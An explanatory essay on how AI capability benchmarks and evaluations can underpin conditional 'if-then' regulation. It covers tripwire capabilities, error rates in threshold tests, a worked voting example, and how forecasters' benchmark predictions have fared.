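# Capability benchmarks in AI governance: thresholds, conditional rules and forecasting track records

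## What a capability benchmark is and how a score can become a rule

A capability benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare what AI systems can do. Companies run benchmarks to see whether a new model beats the last one. Some people who worry about the dangers of AI also fund and build benchmarks. Charlie Steiner, an AI alignment researcher, asked why anyone would count this as safety work in a post on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place. Steiner could see how a test of machine-learning research skill would help a company build a model with that skill, but found it much less clear what a legislator would do with the same test.

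The reply to Steiner made three points. First, anyone who wants to slow or restrict AI development needs to define where the restriction begins, and a measured ability can mark the place. Second, a proposal tied to future test results may win political support that immediate limits would not, because many policymakers doubt that AI will matter very much but would want to regulate it far more if they came to think it would. Third, published results give people who expect rapid progress a chance to build a track record that doubters can check.

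Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, observed that much of the debate over AI policy stems from disagreement over how soon transformative capabilities will arrive. (Chris Painter is policy director at METR, or Model Evaluation and Threat Research, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities.) The political argument for conditional rules is that they let people who disagree about when these capabilities will arrive agree on what should happen when they do.

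### Tasks, scores and human baselines

HumanEval, a simple benchmark that OpenAI researchers released in 2021, contains 164 short programming problems. For each problem, the model writes code from a description of a function, and a computer runs that code against a set of checks. The score is the share of problems on which the code passes. *AI benchmarking has a Y axis problem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly describes the typical benchmark as a mixed collection of tasks plus a rule for combining the results, such as the fraction completed.

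According to the post, such a score can loosely rank models and establish whether a model has reached a stated milestone. It is a poor basis for claims that progress is slowing, or that models are more than halfway to superhuman skill, because equal increases in score can differ in difficulty. The step from 40% to 50% may consist of five easy tasks or five very hard ones. This matters less for rule-making, because a rule depends on whether a model is above or below a threshold. A test can show that without evenly spaced units, though someone still has to work out where the threshold belongs.

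Evaluators often compare a benchmark score with a human baseline, the score that people get on the same tasks with comparable time and tools. Baselines can be wrong for mundane reasons. In *34 - AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*, a July 2024 episode of the podcast AXRP, METR's founder told Daniel Filan about giving one of the organization's tasks to a research engineer from Anthropic. The engineer spent the whole session on an ambitious approach that didn't work and scored nothing, so a baseline built on that session alone would have put expert human performance at zero.

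### Evaluations and uplift studies

A capability evaluation is the whole process of measuring an ability, including the tasks, the tools and effort that testers give the model, the scoring and the report. A benchmark may be one part of it. Barnes told Filan that a benchmark is usually just a data set, whereas METR aims for a protocol. Testers first run the model on a practice set and fix spurious failures, such as a broken tool. They then run it on a separate test set and watch for signs that the measurement has gone wrong. METR also starts with a threat model, a story of how something very bad might happen, and works back to a measurement relevant to it, while a generic benchmark may have no such purpose. In an earlier talk, *Safety evaluations and standards for AI*, Barnes contrasted automated, quantitative benchmarks with the "very high-effort evaluations" that the team was attempting.

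Much of that effort goes into elicitation, which means bringing out a model's full ability during a test. Testers rewrite the prompt, connect the model to software tools, let it retry, or train it further on similar tasks. The result therefore depends on both the model and the testers' effort. Barnes said in 2024 that METR had no systematic way to be confident that some untried trick would not work much better. Its experience with GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, was mildly reassuring. METR had forecast how far the public would surpass its own results after release, and the actual margin was at the low end of the forecast.

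Benchmarks and most evaluations test a model working alone. An uplift study instead compares how well people do a task with and without an AI system's help. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, describes the usual design, in which a treatment group has AI tools and a control group has only basic internet access. The control group may still get some AI help, because search engines now include AI-generated material, participants can open a commercial chatbot after hours, and people who know each other may swap information about the task. This tends to shrink the measured difference and make the AI look less useful than it is. Pay also matters, since a poorly motivated participant may perform very differently from a determined one. A study with few participants may also lack the statistical power to detect a difference that exists, and *STREAM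 (ChemBio)* recommends that reports be clear about this.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support. Safety researchers also tend to use "uplift" to mean added capability that may create risk, while researchers on human performance use it to mean any measurable gain in output.

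### What a result can establish

A test is worth having only if the score reflects the thing people care about. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the real-world ability it claims to measure. The term comes from social science, where a construct is a quantity that nobody can measure directly in the way they measure height. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats a model's capabilities this way and takes mathematical skill as its example. In the simplest version of the underlying mathematics, with scores counted from their average, model *i*'s score on benchmark *j* is

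*x*ᵢⱼ = *λ*ⱼ*f*ᵢ + *e*ᵢⱼ

Here *f*ᵢ is the hidden ability, *λ*ⱼ is how strongly scores on that benchmark depend on it, and *e*ᵢⱼ is everything else, including luck and the quirks of the questions. If MATH and FrontierMath, two mathematics benchmarks, both depend on the same skill, a model that does better than average on one should do better than average on the other. Psychologists call this convergent validity. Discriminant validity requires that scores on tests of different abilities not correlate too strongly.

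Agreement between two benchmarks is only partly reassuring, since they can share a flaw. Barnes pointed out, for example, that medical and legal exams predict job performance fairly well for people but much less well for models, whose strengths are distributed differently. Policymakers cannot assume that benchmark builders have dealt with this problem. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles from leading conferences, found that key concepts are often poorly defined, which limits what anyone can conclude from the scores.

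A benchmark can also fail by saturating, which happens when models score so high on it that it no longer tells them apart. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), which analyses 60 benchmarks, notes that researchers have had no agreed working definition of saturation, and defines it as the point when a benchmark can no longer reliably distinguish the best models. It lists HumanEval as an example of rapid saturation. Saturation is not necessarily bad news, because if the benchmark was valid, models have solved the task. But if the hardest question is easier than the dangerous activity, the benchmark can no longer give warning once models reach the top of it. Barnes suspected that benchmarks are likely to have this problem because people build them from material they can label quickly or scrape from the internet, which models often master before they can do the real work.

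Testers use results either to rule out a dangerous ability, by showing that a model lacks it, or to rule it in, by showing that the model has it. These require different evidence. If the dangerous activity depends on some simpler skill, a quick test of that skill can rule the ability out, provided the model fails despite thorough elicitation. Passing the test doesn't rule the ability in, because the model may still be unable to do the rest of the activity. The choice also determines what happens when a result is ambiguous. If safeguards apply unless the developer rules the ability out, they stay in place, but if they apply only after someone rules it in, the developer can go ahead without them.

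### From harm to duty in five steps

Barnes described to Filan a chain from events in the real world to something a computer can run repeatedly. Regulation adds to the end of that chain. The full sequence is to describe a harm, name the ability needed to cause it, choose a test for that ability, set a cut-off score and attach a duty to it.

Suppose a legislature fears that a criminal gang without specialist skills could use an AI model to shut down a town's water supply. This harm is specific enough to work back from because it identifies the attacker, the resources and the target. People who want immediate restrictions on AI object to this first step, because a rule built from described harms does not cover harms that nobody thought to describe.

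The legislature's advisers next name the ability the gang would need from a model, which is to find an unknown flaw in a water plant's control software and write a working attack without expert guidance. Real proposals tend to be broader. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, included among its candidate "tripwire capabilities" dramatically speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable new software vulnerabilities, and automating AI research. Critics who favour other triggers doubt that anyone can reduce the risk to a few named abilities.

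Testers can't let a model attack a working plant, so they build 50 imitation networks, plant a flaw in each and give the model eight hours per network. This design gives up some realism. In Barnes's account, the most realistic evaluation might be a single task that lasts several weeks and costs thousands or tens of thousands of dollars in computing, while a larger number of short tasks is cheaper and less subject to luck. Whether success on the imitations is good evidence about real plants is a question of construct validity, and whether the testers got the model's best work is a question of elicitation. Both questions are part of the dispute over whether tests can show that a model has crossed a threshold. The choice of test also draws the complaint, hinted at in Steiner's question, that a good measure of an ability helps developers improve it.

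The legislature bases the cut-off on a human baseline. Professional security testers break into 25 of the 50 networks in the same time, so it sets the line at 25, on the view that a model becomes dangerous when its underlying success rate reaches one half. However, a model's score also depends on chance. If each network is an independent try, a model with a true success rate of 45% will still reach 25 more than one time in four, which is a false alarm. A model with a true rate of 55% will fall short about one time in five, which is a miss. Lowering the line to 20 cuts those misses to about one time in a hundred, but the weaker model then sets off a false alarm about four times in five. More tasks would reduce both errors, but the legislature would still have to decide which error is worse.

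The last step is to attach a duty to reaching the line. For example, a developer whose model reaches it must protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft and offer the model's hacking abilities only to customers whose identity it has checked. Carnegie's tripwire includes this step, since it pairs a threshold fixed in advance with a commitment to act. The AI researcher Richard Ngo (2024), in *Twitter thread on AI safety evals*, likewise judged proposed evaluations partly by whether they would motivate a useful response. The practical objection to this step is that governments and companies may see a model cross the line and do little about it.

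### Four positions

Supporters of conditional regulation want to write the rule now and have its main duties begin when a model crosses a capability threshold. The voluntary version is the if-then commitment, which Painter described as a company's conditional red line. Others value benchmarks chiefly as a public record for checking dated predictions about AI against results. Advocates of direct regulation want limits on AI development to take effect immediately, regardless of test results. A fourth group accepts a trigger but would base it on something other than a test score, such as the computing power used in training, a company's spending or a forecast.

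## The case for rules that take effect when a capability is measured

Some safeguards against dangerous AI take years to prepare and cost a lot to run, and nobody knows when, or whether, a model will need them. A government that imposes them today may pay for protection against an ability that never appears, but if it waits for the ability to appear, it may have no safeguards ready. Conditional regulation is meant to avoid both outcomes.

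METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) proposed that a developer list the model abilities it could not handle safely with its current protections, and commit to pause if a model reaches them before the protections improve. METR presented this as a first step that companies could take on their own, and expected that voluntary commitments would not be enough. Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on the idea, extended it to regulators in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer for the Carnegie Endowment.

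### Karnofsky's example

The primer works through one case in detail, a model that could do the job of an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people have this expertise, and very few of them would want to use it to kill. A model that gave the same advice to any determined user would greatly increase the number of people able to carry out an attack.

The tripwire is the ability to advise a malicious person with no relevant expertise well enough to give that person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Karnofsky suggests more than 10% as an example of a substantial chance. This tripwire describes an outcome in the world, so testers still need a way to tell whether a model could bring it about.

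The most direct test would be an uplift study with novices, but nobody can run one because the participants would have to make a weapon. Researchers could instead give volunteers safe laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, though such studies are slow and expensive. They could also have a human expert play a future model and advise volunteers over a chat program. That would show where advice helps most, and researchers could use the transcripts to build automated tests. The cheapest option, and the most common one when Karnofsky wrote, is a set of questions on the underlying science.

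Such questions can help to rule the ability out, but they can't show that a model has it, because answering them is much easier than the tripwire task. Karnofsky would still allow the safeguards to start once tests suggest that the dangerous ability is near, and calls the gap between that point and the ability itself a "buffer". The buffer gives some protection against abilities that testers failed to elicit, but it makes some developers pay for safeguards before their models need them.

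Karnofsky wrote in 2024 that the best models did not seem close to the tripwire. But according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers announced in 2025 that new models had set off early-warning alerts, or that they could not rule out that further testing would show the models had crossed a threshold.

Once the rule applies, the developer must have two safeguards in place. It may offer the model only in ways that would reliably stop a determined person from getting the advice, and it must store the weights so securely that a terrorist group would be very unlikely to obtain them. The first safeguard is of little use without the second, since anyone who holds the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse. A red team (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) checks the first by trying to extract the advice, and certifies the protections only if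 the attempt fails. For the second, Anthropic and Google DeepMind drew on guidelines from RAND, a research organization, which grade security by the kind of thief it could stop.

The same reasoning suggests that a developer should not publish the weights of such a model, but Karnofsky leaves this open because openly released models have large benefits and some risks may justify better security but not a ban on release. The commitment at least narrows the argument to which abilities matter and how to test for them.

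If the safeguards are not ready, the developer must not deploy the model or even store it. In practice this probably means halting further development once the warning signs appear. Delay is costly, so the threat of it gives a company a reason to prepare. Painter observed that company leaders tend to see work on capabilities as essential to the business and security as nice to have. Once a written commitment means that poor security could delay the next model, they hire more people to work on it. A conditional rule can therefore change what developers do long before any model triggers it. The burden is uneven, however. One company of about 30 people told Painter it might have to stop its research and put everyone on security to meet the stricter requirements.

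### The escape clause

A company that stops while a careless rival carries on may lose its lead without making anyone safer. Karnofsky therefore allows early voluntary commitments to include an escape clause that lets the company stop complying if a developer outside the commitment is close to building a more capable model.

METR attached more conditions. The company must believe that the risk from other developers is unacceptably high and have exhausted other ways of preventing it, including intensive advocacy for regulation. It must then tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that it is using the clause and that its own work is no longer safe, and it must keep testing its models.

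These disclosure duties are the most important part of the clause, because without clear duties it would do little more than permit developers to abandon their limits. Painter thought it quite likely that developers would feel pressure to break their own limits because someone else was doing so, and wanted above all to prevent them from pretending that the risk was still under control. If several companies announced that they were crossing lines they would rather respect, governments would at least know that they faced a coordination problem, which they have the power to solve. But in early 2025 Painter still regarded the details as unsettled, including what would count as advocating for state intervention.

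A law reduces the need for an escape clause because it binds domestic rivals equally. It does not cover developers abroad, so a legislature would still have to decide whether progress there could justify suspending the rule.

### Which abilities deserve a tripwire

Company policies published up to mid-2024 named dangerous capabilities without explaining how they were chosen. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed five criteria for choosing them. The criteria rest on the principle that the expected damage safeguards prevent should outweigh their drawbacks, including the benefits people lose when a useful model is delayed or restricted.

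A tripwire must correspond to a plausible way for a widely available model to add to the risks society already faces. It also makes sense only if the safeguards are hard to put in place. If a developer can remove a danger quickly and cheaply, it should do so as soon as the danger seems at all likely, without waiting for a test.

The third criterion is the scale of the damage. Karnofsky looked for threats with a substantial likelihood of a catastrophe costing more than $10 billion, or a "nontrivial" likelihood of one costing more than $100 billion. The damage must remain high after society has had a chance to react, which rules out some familiar dangers. A model that was very good at fraud, for example, might cause early losses, but banks would respond by investing in better detection, perhaps using the same AI.

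Fourth, the description must be precise enough to guide the design of what Karnofsky calls a limit eval, the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in practice. In the weapons example, the model would guide an amateur through an entire safe task of equal difficulty. Once a model passes, no practical test could provide reassurance, and Karnofsky argues that developers should then assume a strong possibility that the model has the ability. Designers of cheaper tests can also use the limit eval as a target by testing for skills a model would need to pass it.

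Finally, the ability should be one that might emerge relatively soon. Karnofsky mostly considered things that some human experts can already do, and asked what would happen if many users each had a copy of such an expert working remotely.

This process produced six candidates. Three are the novice's adviser, automated AI research and faster discovery of software vulnerabilities. The others are a model that would help a moderately resourced state develop more damaging chemical or biological weapons, one that would raise such a state's cyber operations to the level of the top intelligence services, and one that would make professional persuasion far cheaper per person persuaded.

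The evidence for the tripwires is uneven. For pandemics, Karnofsky could point to the trillions of dollars in output lost to COVID-19. For software vulnerabilities, he relied mainly on NotPetya, a 2017 cyberattack that did an estimated $10 billion in damage, and conceded that the case was probably weaker. The right safeguard can also be uncertain. If a model is very persuasive, restricting its use might give an advantage to people willing to break the rules, so the best response may sometimes be to allow its wide use for persuasion. A persuasion tripwire would therefore lead to a closer investigation before anyone chose a safeguard.

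Such rules require people to name the danger beforehand, which they may do badly. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) notes that pandemic influenza topped Britain's official list of risks from 2008 to 2020, yet the preparations did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19. Karnofsky's partial answer in the Carnegie Endowment primer is that different threats often call for the same protection. Secure storage of model weights, for instance, would probably help against dangers nobody has yet described. Karnofsky also accepts that the approach fits sudden catastrophes better than harms that accumulate through many small incidents.

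Vague wording is a more immediate difficulty. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*, collects complaints that companies define their thresholds too loosely for them to work as triggers. OpenAI's 2023 policy, for example, referred to "meaningfully improved assistance", and reasonable observers could disagree about when a model provides that. Pistillo proposes that standards bodies agree on a list of simpler abilities that precede the dangerous ones, for every company to use. Common definitions would make companies easier to compare, but someone would still have to show that the simpler abilities do come first.

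### Working back from an acceptable risk

Capabilities matter here because of the harm they might lead to, and a threshold can refer to that harm directly. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes capability thresholds from risk thresholds. A capability threshold is an ability at which a developer must add safety measures. A risk threshold is the level above which risk is unacceptable, such as a limit on how much a model may raise the probability of a given amount of damage.

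Risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds, since risk is what people want to control. But risk is harder to estimate than capability because it also depends on factors outside the model, including how many people would attempt an attack and what other obstacles they would meet. Koessler and colleagues therefore advise companies to define risk thresholds first, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions.

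Some invented figures show how this might work for the weapons example. Suppose a regulator decides that a model may add at most 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack. If analysts expect one serious attempt every five years, or 0.2 a year, the model may raise each attempt's chance of success by at most

0.001 ÷ 0.2 = 0.005

or half a percentage point. If novices almost never succeed without help, a tripwire at a 10% chance of success would be about twenty times too high. But if analysts expect only one attempt in a century, the permitted increase is ten percentage points, and the 10% tripwire is about right.

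Analysts could easily disagree by a factor of twenty about events this rare, which is a good reason to use the risk threshold as only one input when setting the capability threshold. The calculation is still useful because it makes explicit an assumption about the number of attackers that a capability threshold alone would leave unstated.

### Why two legislators who disagree might support the same rule

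METR hoped that its policies would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought it was too early to worry. Painter argued that sceptics have no reason to object, because if they are right, the policy will never require intervention. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, called the approach "worldview-agnostic".

A simple calculation shows when this is true. Suppose a rule costs 10 whether or not a dangerous capability exists, and prevents harm of 40 only if it does. Legislator A puts the probability *p* that the capability exists at 10%, and legislator B puts it at 70%. A rule that takes effect immediately is worth 40*p* − 10, which is −6 to A and +18 to B, so A votes against it.

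Now suppose that the rule takes effect only if a perfect test detects the capability. Society then incurs the 10 only when it also avoids the 40, so the rule is worth *p*(40 − 10). That is +3 for A and +21 for B, so both vote for it. B gives up nothing to win A's vote, because even B thinks there is a 30% chance that the capability does not exist, and the conditional rule avoids the 10 in that case.

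Real tests make mistakes, for reasons that range from poor elicitation to bad luck. Let *m* be the miss rate, the chance that the test fails to detect a capability that exists, and *f* the false-alarm rate, the chance that it reports one that does not. The value of the conditional rule becomes

*p*(1 − *m*)(40 − 10) − (1 − *p*)*f*(10)

A miss loses the benefit of the rule, and a false alarm imposes its burden without any benefit. With a miss rate of 30% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, A's gain falls to +0.3 and B's to +14.1.

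| Rule | Value to A (capability 10% likely) | Value to B (capability 70% likely) |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect immediately | −6 | +18 |
| Conditional, perfect test | +3 | +21 |
| Conditional, 30% misses and 20% false alarms | +0.3 | +14.1 |

B now prefers the immediate rule. At this false-alarm rate, B's preference switches once the miss rate exceeds about 11%. B would still rather have the conditional rule than no rule, so the choice also depends on what can pass. If B can push for only one rule, and a defeat would mean no rule, B should push for the immediate rule only if its chance of passing is better than 14.1 ÷ 18, or about 78%. Anyone who thinks immediate limits are unlikely to pass has a strong reason to accept the conditional rule, even with a mediocre test.

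A worries more about false alarms. With the miss rate at 30%, A stops supporting the rule once the false-alarm rate passes about 23%. The two legislators therefore disagree about where to set the cut-off. In the earlier example of attacks on imitation water plants, for two models close to the cut-off, lowering it from 25 networks to 20 reduced misses to about 1% but raised false alarms to about 80%. With those error rates, the rule would be worth about +18 to B and −4 to A. The lower cut-off would suit B, who was already willing to regulate, but lose the support of A, whose vote the conditional design was meant to win.

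### What the calculation takes for granted

The two legislators disagree only about how likely the capability is. They agree on the harm and the cost, though real legislators may not. If A put the harm at 8, A would expect the rule to cost more than the harm it prevented even if the capability existed, so no test result should change A's vote. One suggestion in the reply to Steiner on LessWrong was to find out how common this is by asking politicians and their staff what hypothetical test result would change their minds. A politician who cannot name one probably objects to something other than the timing.

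The calculation also assumes that the trigger comes early enough for the rule to prevent all of the harm. If half the harm has become unavoidable by the time the safeguards are working, the conditional rule with a perfect test is worth only +1 to A and +7 to B, and B again does better with the immediate rule. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024), which models such testing mathematically, distinguishes two problems that poor testing can cause, biased estimates of the danger and long lags before anyone notices that a model has crossed a threshold. Karnofsky's buffer guards against lags, but a wider buffer means more false alarms.

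Good tests also take time to build. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends that security and safety policies assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being caught unprepared would do far more harm than building tests too early. B would readily accept that. However, the calculation leaves out the burden of testing, and developers have to plan and test whether or not a dangerous capability ever appears. If that burden exceeds 0.3 in the imperfect case, A votes no. Painter's claim that sceptics have nothing to object to is therefore slightly too strong, since they bear the burden of testing even when they are right.

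Finally, the legislators assume that the government will keep its promise when the time comes. Suppose the test is perfect but B thinks the authorities might not enforce the rule, in which case it would do neither good nor harm. For B, the conditional rule is then worth 21 times the probability of enforcement. If that probability is below about 86%, B prefers an immediate rule that is certain to be enforced. A has less reason to care, because an unenforced rule does A no harm. Sceptics may even find a conditional rule attractive because they doubt that anyone will apply it. An escape clause gives B more reason to worry.

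According to Mengesha and colleagues, one strength of if-then commitments is that they fix who acts and how without requiring anyone to predict when. For a state, that means deciding well before a model crosses the threshold which agency will respond and what legal powers, money and expertise it will have. Otherwise, disagreement over where the threshold lies, or whether a model has crossed it, can block action, as they note has happened in climate negotiations. An agreement that postpones every hard question until the test result arrives would therefore be worth much less than the calculation suggests.

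### Agreeing on responses before the evidence arrives

People outside the AI safety movement have proposed something similar. In September 2024, during a dispute over SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of advanced AI models, Fei-Fei Li, Percy Liang, Dawn Song and other academics published a short statement, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024). They argued that "highly committal" policy should require strong evidence of the risks, and acknowledged that scientific understanding of those risks was still quite limited. They called for a blueprint matching conditions that might arise in society with candidate policy responses, rather than concluding that policymakers should simply wait.

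The blueprint's conditions could include specific harms that had already occurred as well as specific model capabilities. Bommasani and colleagues wanted both laboratory testing and monitoring of real-world misuse of AI, with the recipients of warnings decided in advance. They expected that people who disagreed about how likely an outcome was might still agree on what to do if it happened, as the two legislators do.

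Transformer noted that this closely resembled Karnofsky's if-then commitments. It also pointed out that many people calling for evidence-based policy had opposed SB 1047 and doubted that AI posed catastrophic risks. It challenged them to name the evidence that would justify action, since a demand for evidence can prevent any regulation if nobody specifies what would be enough.

The statement itself did not meet that challenge. Its four milestones were a classification of risks, research on how much AI adds to each risk, a classification of possible interventions, and the blueprint. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) called these easy to agree with but "unworkably vague", because nobody could say what completing them would involve. The criticism is fair, because the statement gives no example of a particular capability level matched with a particular response, and the two-legislator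 argument works only when both are specified.

Supporters of conditional rules themselves had doubts about writing such pairs into law. In 2024, Karnofsky thought it was probably too early for policymakers to prescribe specific commitments. Companies had published the first policies of this kind less than a year before, and many of the tests and safeguards then in use might look ill-conceived after another year or two of learning. A threshold set in statute could stay in force after the science behind it had changed. Transformer agreed that no one yet knew enough about which capabilities to look for, how to test for them or how to reduce the danger. It also warned that if legislators start work only after a model crosses a tripwire, and then need 24 months to pass a law, the law may come too late.

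Transformer preferred a compromise in which the law would require companies to write if-then commitments and keep to them, with official guidance on the contents but no mandated thresholds. It described SB 1047 as taking this approach. The compromise allows thresholds to change as tests improve and makes voluntary promises enforceable, but it also lets each developer set its own thresholds. Mengesha and colleagues found in 2026 that published thresholds still differed substantially between developers, and that there was no reliable way to confirm whether a model had crossed one. In terms of the calculation, A and B would be voting for a rule without knowing its miss rate or false-alarm rate.

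Karnofsky expected companies to experiment first, and formal industry standards and outside audits to follow within one to two years. He thought regulation based on commitments that had proved practical might then be possible "as soon as two or so years from now" (around September 2026). That date depended on the tests and safeguards maturing first.

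## The case for benchmarks as a public record of who predicted what

The two legislators in the voting example disagree about how likely a dangerous capability is, and the conditional rule lets them pass a law without settling that disagreement. Benchmarks might also help settle it. If A and B each record their predictions of what models will score by a certain date, anyone can later check whose predictions were closer and give that person's other views more weight.

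This argument was the third point in the reply to Steiner. It appeals most to people who expect rapid progress, because they ask others to make sacrifices now over something that hasn't happened yet, and successful predictions are among the few kinds of evidence they can offer. They also risk having the benchmark results contradict their predictions.

Much of the public argument about AI cannot be scored. Someone who writes that models "will transform the economy" or "don't really understand" can claim to have been right under almost any outcome. A forecast that the best score on a named test will pass 50% by June 30 has a date, a number and a result that neither the forecaster nor the critic controls. Developers have some control over the result, since they choose which tests to train for and which scores to publish.

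### The 2023 call for harder benchmarks

In November 2023 Open Philanthropy, a funder now called Coefficient Giving, invited proposals for benchmarks that test AI agents, meaning systems that pursue a goal over many steps with tools such as a web browser. Ajeya Cotra, who largely drafted the call, started from a disagreement among experts. Some predicted that agents would outperform professionals at virtually all tasks within five to twenty years, while others expected a modest effect on a few sectors. Even a perfect score on existing benchmarks would not have settled the disagreement, because most tested chatbots on self-contained questions and the few for agents used games or simple web searches.

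The call pointed to a forecasting tournament from the year before, in which experts who were worried about an AI catastrophe and experts who were sceptical of one had made the same predictions about two well-known benchmarks. Scores on those benchmarks therefore could not show which group was right.

Open Philanthropy therefore wanted tests whose results would matter to both sceptics and worried experts. High scores should make a sceptic much more open to the idea that agents could soon automate large parts of important professions or pose catastrophic risks. A worried expert should worry less, for the time being, if agents scored poorly. The second condition matters because a sceptic would rightly dismiss a test that could only raise the alarm.

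The call set out three priorities, the "three Cs". The first was construct validity, which favored tasks from real professions over games. The second was that the hardest tasks be consequential, meaning that a wide range of researchers would expect an agent that could do them to have massive economic effects or pose massive risks. An extreme example was Mustafa Suleyman's proposal to tell an AI system to make a million dollars. More typical tasks would take a professional a few hours or longer. The third was a continuous scale, with partial credit or tasks of graded difficulty, because scores on several benchmarks had jumped from under 10% to over 50% in a short time, and sudden jumps give little warning.

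To get these qualities, Open Philanthropy was willing to accept benchmarks that were expensive to run, needed human graders or had only ten or twenty tasks. Such small benchmarks are less useful for forecasting, because luck can considerably change a score based on twenty tasks. Open Philanthropy also considered whether the benchmarks might speed up dangerous AI, and decided that the benefits were larger. It made $25 million in grants. A companion call, Open Philanthropy's *RFP on studying and forecasting the real-world impacts of systems*, led to another $2 million. In that call, Open Philanthropy was especially interested in conditional forecasts of what would happen in the world if models reached a given score.

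### How to score a forecaster

The usual measure for yes/no questions is the Brier score. For each question, take the probability *p* that the forecaster gave, subtract the outcome *o* (1 for yes, 0 for no), and square the result. The score is the average over *N* questions:

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *o*ᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better. A forecaster who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while one who says 50% scores 0.25 either way. Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to be honest, because someone who believes the chance is *p* but announces *q* expects a score of *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which is lowest when *q* equals *p*.

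Suppose a bull on AI progress answers ten questions of the form "will models reach this score by December?" and says 80% every time. A sceptic says 20% every time, and models reach the score in seven of the ten cases. The bull's Brier score is (7 × 0.04 + 3 × 0.64) ÷ 10 = 0.22, and the sceptic's is 0.46. Lower is better, so the bull has beaten the sceptic, but has done only slightly better than someone who answered 50% every time, who would score 0.25.

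Each yes was four times as probable on the bull's view as on the sceptic's, and each no was four times as probable on the sceptic's. If the questions are independent, the seven yeses and three noes together favour the bull by 4⁷ ÷ 4³ = 4⁴, or 256 to 1. An onlooker who began with odds of ten to one in favour of the sceptic should now have odds of about 26 to 1 in favour of the bull.

But benchmark scores tend to rise together, so a long list of correct predictions can contain much less evidence than its length suggests. If all ten questions depended on whether one new training method worked, they would amount to little more than a single question, and the evidence would be closer to 4 to 1. The same onlooker should then still favour the sceptic, by 2.5 to 1. Real sets of questions fall somewhere between independence and full dependence. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI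 progress* notes that scores on the five benchmarks in one survey were quite correlated, perhaps because all five draw on the same underlying ability.

### The forecasts that everyone got wrong

Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor, set up an early contest of this kind in August 2021. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted what the best scores on four benchmarks would be on June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025, with $5,000 in prizes for each question. The two benchmarks that attracted the most attention were MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems that Steinhardt's group had built, and MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level.

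The best MATH score was 6.9% when the forecasts were made. The forecasters expected it to reach 12.7% by June 2022, but it reached 50.3%, as Steinhardt reported in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022). On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and models reached about 68%. Both results were in the far tail of the forecasters' probability distributions. However, progress was somewhat slower than they expected on a test of whether models can withstand images altered to fool them.

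The Hypermind forecasters had some excuses. The record MATH score came out on the day the question closed, and Hypermind's software limited how much uncertainty they could express. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good track record whose software had no such limit. The record score of 50.3% was already around the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026. Steinhardt himself had been surprised in 2021 that the Hypermind crowd expected MATH to pass 50% as early as 2025. The episode was good evidence that progress had been faster than informed people expected, but it didn't show that anyone's judgement deserved special trust.

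The next round showed clearer differences between forecasters. Steinhardt published personal forecasts in July 2022 and graded them in *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023). The MATH result, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast, and the MMLU result fell at the 66th. Steinhardt judged the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, to be about as accurate as those personal forecasts and the Hypermind forecasters to be the worst, but cautioned that this rested on two questions.

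Steinhardt also graded the reasoning in the July post. The post had listed ways models might improve, and most of them happened, but it had left out that larger models usually train on more data too. This check is worth copying because a forecaster who gets the right number for the wrong reason is less useful the next year.

Even a forecasting question with a numerical answer needs careful rules. Soon after the 2023 deadline, a version of GPT-4 that could run its own code scored 84.3% on MATH. The result would not have counted even if it had come earlier, because the rules barred calculators. Many contest problems become much easier for a solver who can try a thousand answers.

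### A tournament meant to produce agreement

The tournament Open Philanthropy had cited was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 172 questions of 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate prediction on general topics. The participants worked in teams and could win money for accuracy. The organisers hoped that combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill would produce shared estimates of the danger from AI, pandemics and other threats. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that the two groups did not converge.

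By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
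| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

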